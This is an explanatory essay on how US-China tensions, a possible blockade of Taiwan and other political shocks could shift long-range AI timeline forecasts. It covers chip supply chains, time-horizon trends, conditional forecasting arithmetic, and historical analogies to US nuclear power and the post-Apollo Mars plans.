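# How US-China relations, Taiwan and political stability could change AI forecasts

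## What a long-range AI forecast is, and where politics enters it

A long-range AI forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do years or decades from now, and usually of when they will be able to do it. Forecasters survey researchers, pool the bets of a crowd, or extend a trend that has held for some years. Extending a trend has become the usual starting point. These trends formed while Taiwan's factories kept shipping chips, so extending them tacitly assumes that similar political conditions will continue.

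Suppose two forecasters start from the same trend, the growth of AI systems' time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated reliability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace since. The forecasters agree on the data, the curve that fits them and the horizon that would count as the milestone. But one assumes that Taiwan will keep supplying AI chips in growing numbers, while the other thinks deliveries may stop for part of the period. They will publish different dates, and arguing about machine learning will not resolve the difference, because it comes from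 their assumptions about chip supply.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a simple model of how chip deliveries affect the trend in AI capabilities. In the model, the time horizon is a function of "effective" training compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is the compute (computing power) that a developer spends on training and *A* is the quality of its algorithms. The growth of *A* depends on *E*, the compute that researchers spend on experiments, and on a term *A*<sup>1−β</sup>, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If deliveries stop, data centres keep their installed compute, the chips they already have, but neither *C* nor *E* can grow as before. Training runs stop getting larger, and researchers cannot run some of the experiments that would have made each run more efficient.

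The model assumes that compute, rather than research labour, is the bottleneck on AI progress, and some forecasters reject that assumption. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly on a fixed stock of chips, a crisis over Taiwan would matter less to the forecast.

### What a forecast predicts

The most familiar kind of AI forecast is a timeline, which predicts when AI will reach a stated level of capability and is best given as probabilities by year. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, but forecasters define it differently, and the definition can affect the forecast more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

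Part of that difference arises after the capability exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish a system's first appearance, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. A law against unsupervised AI in hospitals and courts would delay the use and the effects, but might not slow laboratory work. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly treats regulation as a strong reason to expect a longer gap before AI spreads through the economy.

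Other forecasts concern speed, particularly "takeoff", the time from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. A government could let a company reach AGI on schedule, then require a year of testing before the company used the system for its own research. That would lengthen the takeoff without changing the date of AGI.

A forecast can also cover who leads. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, for example, estimates how the world's regions will share AI compute up to 2031. In November 2026 the US government restricted China's use of data centres abroad. Chris Miller's *The chip war’s next battleground* places this step within a wider contest over AI supply chains. According to World Journal's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場*, a fuller Chinese-language account of his argument, operators of data centres outside China must apply for a licence before they supply AI compute to companies inside it. Operators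 may be able to rent the same machines to someone else. To the extent that they do, the world has as much AI compute as before and the date of the first AGI hardly moves, but Chinese companies lose ground.

A war over Taiwan could have the opposite effect, leading a forecaster to push the date back but leave the ranking of countries unchanged. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says such a war would almost certainly slow AI progress. It describes who would come out ahead as much less certain, because China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute.

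Finally, some forecasts concern how far governments will control AI. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, is also run by its creators as a tabletop exercise. Most sessions end with superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all mental work, but they differ in who controls it. In some, governments barely react and the leading company takes power. The sessions show only what the players found plausible, so the share that end a certain way is not an estimate of that outcome's probability. They do illustrate why predicting the technology is not enough to predict who will control it.

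Politics can also make AI arrive sooner. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, participants who explained their views on timing mentioned both a possible US-China race and US government actions that they thought had already brought AI closer.

### What AI progress needs

*AI in 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, examines five inputs: compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. A slightly different list is more useful for seeing where politics enters: compute, money, researchers, electricity, and permission to build and deploy. Data also matters, but governments affect it mostly through permission, for instance through copyright and privacy law.

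Compute is the input most exposed to a single event, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. An export control also reduces someone's supply of chips, but the chips may still go to another customer, while a blockade may keep them from reaching anyone. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia fallout hastens global investor exodus from TSMC shares* (2026), the portfolio manager Joe Tigay says export restrictions can make a chipmaker lose a buyer, whereas a blockade can keep it from shipping chips to buyers it already has.

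If trends continue, Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A war far from any chip factory can make that money more expensive to borrow. In World Journal's summary of Miller, the view from Beijing is that a drawn-out war in Iran has raised diesel prices, inflation has followed, and higher interest rates now hinder the building of American data centres.

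Washington could plausibly reduce the supply of researchers by ending work visas for foreign AI engineers. How much that would matter depends on what the time-horizon model above assumes about the limits on experiments. A laboratory can lose some staff without slowing much if its experiments are limited by a shortage of chips, but not if they are limited by a shortage of people with good ideas. A forecaster has to settle which shortage applies before estimating the effect of a visa policy.

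State politics could also affect AI development by limiting access to electricity. Training runs on the scale that Epoch AI projects would draw gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city. If a state legislature barred new data centres from its grid, a developer could have enough chips, money and staff but no power to run the chips. The developer might build in another state, in which case the ban would only delay the project.

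Permission differs from the physical inputs because a government can withdraw it while they all remain in place. The government can also restore it with a signature, whereas a destroyed factory would have to be rebuilt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes what a large withdrawal might involve. Inspectors would start with memory production, processor fabrication, and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly. The commentary also considers a country that joins the treaty, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Its factories could keep producing for years.

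*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher spending on hardware and more efficient algorithms to get one growth rate for effective compute, conservatively about tenfold a year. If an event stopped one of these factors from growing, effective compute would still grow, but more slowly. However, Epoch AI points to some evidence that developing new algorithms requires growing compute, and the time-horizon model is built on the same assumption. A forecaster who lowers the growth of chips but not of algorithms has therefore probably not lowered the forecast enough.

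### How an AI chip is made, and why Taiwan matters

American companies design most AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leader, followed by AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators. Companies called foundries then manufacture the processors. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry, and Taiwan makes more than nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, which requires lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Most of that memory comes from South Korea.

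The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working accelerator, and TSMC does most of this in Taiwan too. Packaging used to be routine, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that it now determines how fast data moves, how much power the accelerator draws, how well it sheds heat, and how many usable systems a manufacturer gets from a batch of expensive parts. It also limits what a new factory elsewhere can achieve, since even chips made in the United States have to travel to Taiwan for packaging, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The Taiwanese factories in turn have some suppliers in China, which World Journal lists as a source of chipmaking gases and circuit boards.

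Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that when one supplier dominates a step like this, the worry should be losing the supply rather than the change in price that economists would normally ask about. A specialised input is a small share of the finished product's cost, so even a steep rise in its price barely changes what the buyer pays, but the product can't be made without it. A forecast that treats trouble in Taiwan as a rise in the cost of chips will miss the main danger, which is that buyers might be unable to get chips at any price for some time.

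Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people. The People's Republic of China has never ruled it but claims it as its territory, to be taken by force if necessary (Council on Foreign Relations, *Taiwan Explained*). The United States has recognised Beijing and not Taipei since 1979, but it keeps close unofficial ties with the island and sells it arms. It also maintains what the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) calls "strategic ambiguity" about whether it would defend the island.

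China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI boom. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit the island could bring, and notes that Chinese regulators are considering banning Chinese companies from using foreign foundries. If she is right, a conflict could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI trends would not help predict when.

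### The terms a forecaster needs

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | A forecast that assumes no major political disruption | The median year for AGI if chips, money and staff keep growing on trend |
| Conditional forecast | A forecast that holds only if a stated event happens | The median year for AGI if China blockades Taiwan in 2028 |
| All-things-considered forecast | A forecaster's final view, after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out | A model gives 2030; its builder distrusts parts of it and publishes 2032 |
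| Shock | A sudden event outside the technical trend that changes the inputs to AI progress | A war that closes Taiwan's ports |
| Annual hazard | The rate at which an event is expected per year, given that it has not yet happened | 0.02 a year, or close to one chance in fifty within the next year |

A baseline forecast is a starting point, and someone can publish one without believing that peace will last. Epoch AI recommends assuming that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it won't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data technically feasible until around 2030. This means that chip production and energy supply need not stop the growth, though a government or a war might.

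Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions because, they argue, officials can do little with a bare probability. An official can act on a forecast of how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. Conditional forecasts also separate disagreements about how likely an event is from disagreements about its effects. For example, two people may disagree about how likely a blockade is but agree on what it would do to AI.

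All-things-considered forecasts are harder to interpret because forecasters make part of the adjustment in their heads. Eli Lifland, for instance, moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 after weighing what the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) might have left out. Readers of any such forecast still have to ask which factors the forecaster considered.

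Some political changes happen gradually rather than as shocks. When officials tighten an export rule a little each year, the trend already includes part of the rule's effect, so a forecaster who deducts the whole effect will count that part twice.

If the hazard is a constant *h* a year, the chance that the event happens within *T* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>. For example, if *h* = 0.02, the chance is 2.0% over one year and 18.1% over ten. People often add the yearly chances, which would give 20% over ten years. That is slightly too high because it counts the chance in later years even if the event has already happened. If the hazard changes from year to year, the forecaster replaces *hT* with the sum of the yearly hazards.

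An event can delay AGI only if it happens before AGI arrives, so the same hazard is more likely to affect a forecast with a longer timeline. With *h* = 0.02, and counting from the end of 2026, the chance that the event happens before AGI is about 4% if AGI is expected at the end of 2028 and about 32% if it is expected at the end of 2045.

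## Finding what a forecast already assumes about politics

Forecasters rarely state that they expect peace in the Taiwan Strait, so readers usually have to infer this assumption from how they built the forecast. Inferring it takes four steps.

1. Read the stated conditions. They often sit in a caption or a bracket, and a phrase such as "if current trends continue" can change what the headline date means.
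2. List the inputs. Some forecasts have several, such as compute, staff and data. Others have only the calendar.
3. Mark the inputs that the forecaster extends without interruption, and for each one name an event that would interrupt it. Steady chip deliveries imply no blockade, for example, and ever larger training runs imply no government order to stop them.
4. Look through the final adjustments for war, regulation or a pause. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, for instance, give war and regulation their own probabilities in a chain of conditions for AGI by 2043, so anyone who disagrees can change those numbers.

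If the last step finds nothing, the forecaster may have forgotten about war or judged its effect too small to list. It is safest to treat the date as a baseline forecast and add a separate allowance for war, though this may count a little of the effect twice.

### A trend that depends only on the date

The time-horizon trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's extrapolation is a pure baseline forecast. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the extrapolation assumes that time horizons keep growing exponentially with calendar time, so the date is the only input. The slope combines the effects of chips, money and staff, and a reader has no separate number to lower if chip deliveries stop.

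A reader can still estimate how much error a shock would cause in the forecast. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo (2026), the founder of the AI Futures Project, estimated in April, and a shock halves the pace for a year. The horizon then doubles one and a half times that year instead of three. It ends the year at little more than a third of its forecast length, but if the old pace then returns, every later milestone arrives only six months late.

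METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, comes closer to addressing interruptions. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident of this.

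That is not evidence that chip supply is secure. METR was looking for obstacles from inside one company, and Anthropic's training records cannot show whether Taiwan will keep exporting chips. METR also did not find that progress no longer needs more chips. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That conclusion does not address what would happen if compute stopped growing.

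### A model with an input for chips

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts from METR's trend but makes progress depend on the leading developer's compute and workforce. It projects both over time, allowing for slower growth as chip production, investment, recruitment and energy run into limits. The model predicts superhuman coding about five years later than the same team's previous model did, and lower projections of compute and workforce account for roughly one of those years.

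To represent a blockade, a forecaster could lower the compute projection for the affected years and run the model again. The standard projection does not cover this case because it describes gradual limits, such as a foundry being unable to build factories fast enough. That foundry still delivers more chips each year, while a blockaded one may deliver none.

The builders also run many simulations with different settings, which produces a wide spread of dates. Even a wide spread reflects only uncertainty about the settings, so it accounts for a possible war only if one of the settings represents war.

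Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, moved the Automated Coder milestone from late 2030 to mid-2032. An Automated Coder is an AI system that can do all the coding at a company building AGI and so replace its coding staff. Lifland gives two main reasons for the change. First, the model probably has limitations and mistakes that nobody has found. The team's earlier model had put a similar milestone in December 2028. His instinct at the time was 2030, which he later thought looked more accurate. Second, the model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and he suspects that data could be a bottleneck.

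Neither reason is political. Lifland lists every adjustment he considered in a supplement, which would show whether he allowed for war or a pause. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reports that the team's all-things-considered forecasts do not mention a conflict. If the supplement does include such an allowance, it was not one of the main reasons, so it explains at most a small part of the year-and-a-half shift. Adding a separate allowance for Taiwan to Lifland's median therefore carries little risk of double counting.

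Kokotajlo instead kept the same model's median and widened the spread at both ends, leaving a 6% chance that there is still no AGI in 2050. That 6% could include scenarios with a long war or a lasting ban, but the reasons he gives are technical, such as doubts about how to read METR's trend.

The builders offer one general defence against surprises, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, a trend that began in 2019 deserves some confidence until the early 2030s, and the model's results for the 2040s deserve much less, whatever eventually breaks the trend.

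### A condition that excludes slowdowns

The team has brought its dates forward since then.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Median mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Median mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Median 2027 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which puts Lifland's previous median in early 2032, slightly sooner than his December figure. The reasons for the change were again technical. METR had updated its measurements, newer models had stayed on the fast trend, and both men had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

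In August the team made its forecasts explicitly "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The forecasts estimate when a milestone would arrive if nobody held AI back. The condition would fail if a company paused training, a government required a year of testing or a treaty capped compute.

To get from such a forecast to an all-things-considered one, the reader has to supply two more numbers. Let *F* be the event that development goes as fast as it can, and *A* the event that the milestone arrives by a given year. Then

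*P*(*A*) = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*A* | *F*) + (1 − *P*(*F*)) × *P*(*A* | not *F*).

Suppose the conditional median is the end of 2028, so *P*(*A* | *F*) is 50% for that date. If the reader gives *F* a 70% chance, and the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by then without *F*, the overall probability is 38%. The all-things-considered median then falls after 2028, even though the reader accepts everything in the technical model.

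In the autumn of 2026 a slowdown was a real possibility. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown with the support of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. The forecasters themselves would like the condition to fail, and the AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing American AI development eleven days before the August forecasts. If governments adopt those proposals and the milestone then arrives late, the delay will not be evidence that the technical model was wrong. Anyone scoring the forecast should therefore first check whether its condition held.

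It is harder to say how a war fits the condition. A blockade would reduce the supply of chips and so slow the fastest feasible pace. If that phrase means the fastest pace possible with the chips available, a blockade is consistent with the condition, and the forecast should already allow for one. But it could also mean the pace developers could reach with normal supplies, in which case the forecast does not cover a blockade. A reader who uses the August dates should say which reading they adopted, because it determines whether to add an allowance for Taiwan.

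The wording changed again in the AI Futures Project's update of 10 November, which followed METR's study of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi quotes the update's main results in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that can fully automate AI research, will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Lifland's median was previously around 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here, will exist before 2028. Taken literally, the condition covers only deliberate slowdowns of AI, so these forecasts should include the risk of a war. The biggest reason the forecasts changed was METR's study, which concerns progress inside Anthropic and has no bearing on that risk.

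thezvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that collective action to slow development would lengthen the timelines.

### A scenario in which AI drives the politics

AI 2027 includes many political events, and those in Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, are all government reactions to advances in AI. The US government takes notice in early 2027 and draws AI companies into a relationship like that of defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading American system (the numbers that make up the trained model), and an arms race follows. Later, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. The scenario does not include a war that begins for reasons unrelated to AI and cuts off the supply of chips.

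In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why scenarios tend to include too few shocks. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, an author who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include one. But the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97<sup>36</sup>, or about 67%. Lifland thinks his team probably should have included more such events, although critics would then have attacked whichever ones it picked.

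The year in the title of AI 2027 is easy to mistake for a median forecast. Lifland says that nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years for AI to automate all human work, while Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication. Political shocks mostly move probability from earlier years to later ones, which makes the median later but may not change the most likely year. A team can therefore consistently set its scenario in the most likely year and leave out war, but readers who treat that year as the median will expect full automation too soon.

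AI 2027 in effect forecasts that rivalry with China would rule out a long pause in AI development, though this is easy to overlook. In the happier of its two endings, the leading company slows down. Lifland says the team tried to write a version that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not find realistic geopolitical assumptions that allowed more time. A reader who thinks an agreement between Washington and Beijing is more likely than the team did would need to change this part of the scenario, but not the technical appendices.

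The tabletop exercises let players make the political decisions that the written scenario fixes in advance. This tests a wider range of government reactions to AI, but does not necessarily add events unrelated to AI. Before drawing conclusions from a session, readers can ask the organisers whether a war could start for reasons other than AI and whether it would reduce anyone's compute. If not, the fact that most sessions reach superintelligence is no evidence that AI progress would continue through a war.

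### A crowd with no common list of inputs

Metaculus pools the predictions of many volunteer forecasters, and Manifold is a prediction market. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, based on a combination of questions from both platforms.

Forecasts like this easily pass the first step of the audit. An unconditional question about when AGI will arrive covers every possible future, including those with a war or a ban, so the crowd's date is in that sense an all-things-considered forecast. But these forecasts fail the second step, because the participants share no list of inputs. One may have thought hard about Taiwan while another copied a date from a technical model that leaves it out. If enough participants copy the model's date, the crowd's forecast will repeat the omission while appearing to account for everything.

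A forecasting platform could reveal what a forecast assumes about politics by asking a conditional question alongside the main one. Suppose a crowd gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance overall, a blockade of Taiwan in time to matter a 15% chance, and AGI by 2035 a 40% chance if the blockade happens. For these numbers to be consistent, the chance of AGI by 2035 without a blockade has to be (0.60 − 0.15 × 0.40) / 0.85, or about 64%. If the same people say 60% when asked directly about a world without a blockade, they have left the blockade out of their main forecast. That forecast should have been 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 57%, which is three percentage points lower.

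Surveys of experts have the same weakness, and their results also depend on how the questions are worded. The AI Futures Project notes that answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers changed greatly depending on whether the question gave years and asked for probabilities, or gave probabilities and asked for years. A difference of a few percentage points due to politics would be hard to detect in such answers.

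### War before advanced AI

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* objects that AI forecasts usually treat a conflict over Taiwan as a result of AI, if they include one at all. In AI 2027, China considers an invasion or blockade only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario the paper cites, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects.

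According to the post, China may act against Taiwan before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building up its forces, including barges designed for landing troops, and some analysts think its military aims to be ready for a Taiwan conflict by 2027. Two possible motives are unrelated to AI. China's leaders may believe they have only a few years before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country relative to the United States, and Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

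The post does not claim expertise on China, and the evidence shows motive and preparation for an invasion but not a date. An army that is ready in 2027 may not attack that year, or ever. But the argument works without a date, as long as the yearly chance of an invasion is large enough to matter over the period before AGI. The prediction-market odds that the post cites would be enough.

If the post is right, forecasts that treat war as a result of AI underestimate the effect of war. They place the conflict late, when developers already have many chips installed and AI systems may be doing much of the research. An earlier blockade would come when developers have fewer chips and depend more on new deliveries. A war that starts for other reasons could also become a war about AI. The post suggests that leaders might recognise the importance of AGI during the fighting, and that chip factories and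 data centres could then become targets.

### When leaving politics out is reasonable

According to the post, a forecaster may build a model without such shocks, as long as they say so and, if the chance of a shock is significant, estimate that chance.

A forecasting model is easier to test if it leaves out politics. Anyone can compare a predicted doubling time with new measurements within months. Kokotajlo, for example, said in advance that he would shorten his timeline if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. A 2% yearly chance of a blockade can't be checked this way, because ten years without one would be unsurprising whether the true figure was 1% or 3%. If one model contained both kinds of prediction, its builders could explain away a year of slow AI progress as political bad luck. These are good reasons to leave politics out as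 long as the output is labelled a baseline, but not once someone uses the date to plan or publishes it as a final view.

Improving a forecast's technical model does not remove the need for the political correction. An error in the time-horizon trend could make the forecast too early or too late, while a blockade would almost always cause delay. Modellers can still argue that the technical uncertainties are larger. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, replacing an accelerating time-horizon trend with a plain exponential one moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. That is a good reason to work on the shape of the trend first.

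Advanced AI may also arrive before any shock, as the post acknowledges. It says that the many people who once expected a takeoff around 2027 could reasonably ignore a conflict unrelated to AI, and that its argument matters less to anyone confident of rapid progress before 2030. By that standard, the argument is considerably weaker for anyone who believes the November update.

However, a forecaster who relies on this reply should look at the whole distribution, not only the median. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, and AGI is equally likely to arrive in one year or in ten. The chance that a shock comes first is 2% in the early case and 18% in the late one. The average is 10%, but someone who looked only at the early date would estimate 2%. The reply works for a forecaster who gives late dates very little probability, but in December 2025 Lifland still gave a 10% chance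 to dates after 2085.

Past trends already include the effects of some disruptions. The time-horizon trend since 2019 covers a pandemic, a worldwide chip shortage and American restrictions on chip exports to China. A forecaster who extends the trend and then lowers the forecast to allow for more events of that size will probably lower it too much. But Taiwan's ports never closed in those years, which is little evidence about the risk of a closure. Even if that risk had been 2% a year, there would have been an 89% chance of six years without one. Extending the trend therefore accounts for ordinary friction, but not for an event larger than any in the record.

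Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 is a small piece of evidence that political events are predictable enough to be worth adding to an AI forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, so his date for the political event was closer.

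## Deciding which political factors belong in a forecast

If a forecast leaves politics out, a forecaster could add almost any political factor to it, from a war to a new visa rule. Most would not change the forecast. Four tests help identify those that would.

1. Is the event likely enough to happen within the forecast's period?
2. Would it change an input to AI progress by a large amount?
3. Is its effect missing from the past trend?
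4. Would including it change a decision that someone bases on the forecast?

A blockade of Taiwan passes all four tests over a long enough period, while a routine cabinet change, such as a new US commerce secretary, fails most of them. The commerce secretary runs the department that licenses exports of AI chips. The blockade's hazard is again an illustrative 0.02 a year.

| Test | Blockade of Taiwan | New commerce secretary, same policy |
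|---|---|---|
| Likely enough? | 2% over one year, 18% over ten | Almost certain |
| Large change in an input? | Yes: Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips | No: at worst some licences are late |
| Missing from the trend? | Yes: Taiwan's ports have stayed open | No: secretaries have always come and gone |
| Changes a decision? | Yes, for chip buyers and governments | Hardly ever |

The first two tests should be applied together, by multiplying an event's probability by its effect. Suppose AGI is ten years away, and there is an 18% chance of a blockade before then that would delay it by two years. The expected delay is 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 years, or about nineteen weeks. An event half as likely that caused twice the delay would deserve the same attention. Because the most damaging events are often the rarest, it would be a mistake to ignore everything below a fixed probability, such as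 10%.

If a new commerce secretary arrived every two years and each handover delayed AI progress by two weeks, the handovers would add up to ten weeks over ten years, more than half the figure for the blockade. On the first two tests alone, cabinet changes would look like a serious factor.

The third test excludes cabinet changes. They also happened while the trend was forming, so the trend already reflects any delays they cause. If an event happened *r*<sub>0</sub> times a year in that period, the forecaster expects it *r*<sub>1</sub> times a year in future, and it causes a delay *d* each time, then the correction over *T* years is roughly (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>) × *d* × *T*. The correction for cabinet changes is zero because the two rates are equal. For a blockade, *r*<sub>0</sub> is zero, so the forecaster adds the whole expected delay.

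A new secretary may bring a new policy, such as an end to all chip exports to China. The forecaster should then test the policy and treat the appointment as a sign that it may be coming.

The result of the fourth test depends on who uses the forecast. A company deciding whether to order chips this year or next would want to know about the blockade, because it might order early. A legislator whose bill will take three years to pass would probably start now whether AGI is ten years away or ten years and four months. Someone who publishes a forecast for unknown readers cannot run this test, so including the factor is safer.

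### Factors that act through other factors

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used a version of the fourth test when it built a set of AI scenarios in 2024 and 2025. It listed 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions in AI, and kept the nine that were most independent of one another. The shorter list was more practical because the Centre treated each parameter as a yes-or-no question and considered every combination of answers. Nine questions give 512 combinations, while 25 would give more than 33 million.

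The parameters the Centre dropped included a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply and the 2024 US presidential election. It classed both as "upstream", meaning they matter mainly through their effects on other things, such as whether AI systems automate AI research.

That is reasonable for scenarios, because their readers can imagine any cause for a delay in automated research. But someone estimating probabilities can safely drop the war as a separate factor only if their estimate for automated research is already lower because of it.

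### US nuclear power

American nuclear power shows how wrong officials can be when they extend a trend in a new technology. Between 1965 and 1973, utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency responsible for developing civilian nuclear power, forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, where one gigawatt is about one large reactor. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports that the country had 99 gigawatts in May 1994 and that utilities never completed any reactor ordered after 1973. Capacity hardly changed between then and 2000, so even the low end of the forecast was about eight times too high.

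Officials lowered their forecasts several times along the way.

| Forecast | Gigawatts | Multiple of the 1994 figure |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972 | 825–1,500 | 8–15 |
| AEC, 1974, low case | 850 | 8.6 |
| The AEC's successor, 1975, low case | 625 | 6.3 |
| GAO, 1979, orders continue | 340 | 3.4 |
| GAO, 1979, no new construction permits | 152 | 1.5 |

The 1974 and 1975 figures come from a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The last two are scenarios by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. All the figures are for 2000 except the last, which is a maximum for the early 1990s.

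GAO's 340 gigawatts reflects what the government expected before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. Official expectations had therefore already fallen about two-thirds of the way from 825 to 99 gigawatts, so most of the fall can't be blamed on the accident, or on the stricter safety rules and ten-month halt to new operating licences that followed. In GAO's other scenario, no more construction permits were issued and utilities finished the plants they already had permits for. A forecaster who chose that scenario would have been right about the permits but still about 50% too high, because utilities gave up on many plants that they were allowed to build.

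The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) can be used to roughly separate politics from cost and demand as reasons for cancelling reactors. By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the capacity they had ordered. They often gave more than one reason for a cancellation.

| Reason the utilities gave | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower expected growth in electricity demand | About 50 |
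| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Nuclear power no longer cheaper than the alternatives | 18 |
| Refusal by a state authority | 6 |

Politics stopped six reactors out of 100 if only state refusals count as political, and at most 43 if every reactor for which a utility mentioned regulation is added. It is hard to narrow that range because the categories overlap. Some states refused a plant because demand was too low or another source was cheaper. But private utilities needed state commissions' permission to raise electricity prices, so some of the difficulty in raising money was also political.

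Utilities also had a motive to blame regulators. The Energy Information Administration checked their stated reasons against industry conditions and concluded that regulation alone was not enough to justify a cancellation. But regulation could lengthen construction and raise costs until a coal plant looked better. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) similarly lists slower demand growth first among its five reasons, then finance, then regulation.

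Slower growth in demand cannot fully explain the cancellations, because it affected coal too. Over the same years, utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, whose total capacity was about a fifth of that of the cancelled reactors. Nuclear plants took longer to build, cost more and had less certain final costs, and regulation made all three problems worse.

These are reasons for cancelling reactors, but utilities never ordered most of the missing capacity. The Energy Information Administration's figures imply total orders of about 244 gigawatts. If utilities had built all of those reactors, the AEC's low forecast would still have been almost 600 gigawatts too high. Politics may explain more of why orders did not resume later. A late-1980s GAO report attributes the lack of orders at the time to increased costs and strong public opposition.

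So a forecaster in 1972 who had added hostile politics and changed nothing else would probably have corrected the smaller part of the error. The AEC's trend also reflected political support. Federal money for submarine reactors had paid for much of the early development of the design that most plants used, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a catastrophic accident. The third test should therefore also cover political support that is already reflected in a trend but may end.

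### A crewed mission to Mars

The plans to send astronauts to Mars after the Apollo Moon landings come closer to a purely political failure. In September 1969 a group chaired by the US vice-president offered President Nixon several space programmes, the fastest of which would have put people on Mars in the 1980s. Nixon adopted none of them. In January 1972 he instead approved the Space Shuttle, which could only reach low Earth orbit, and no one has yet gone to Mars.

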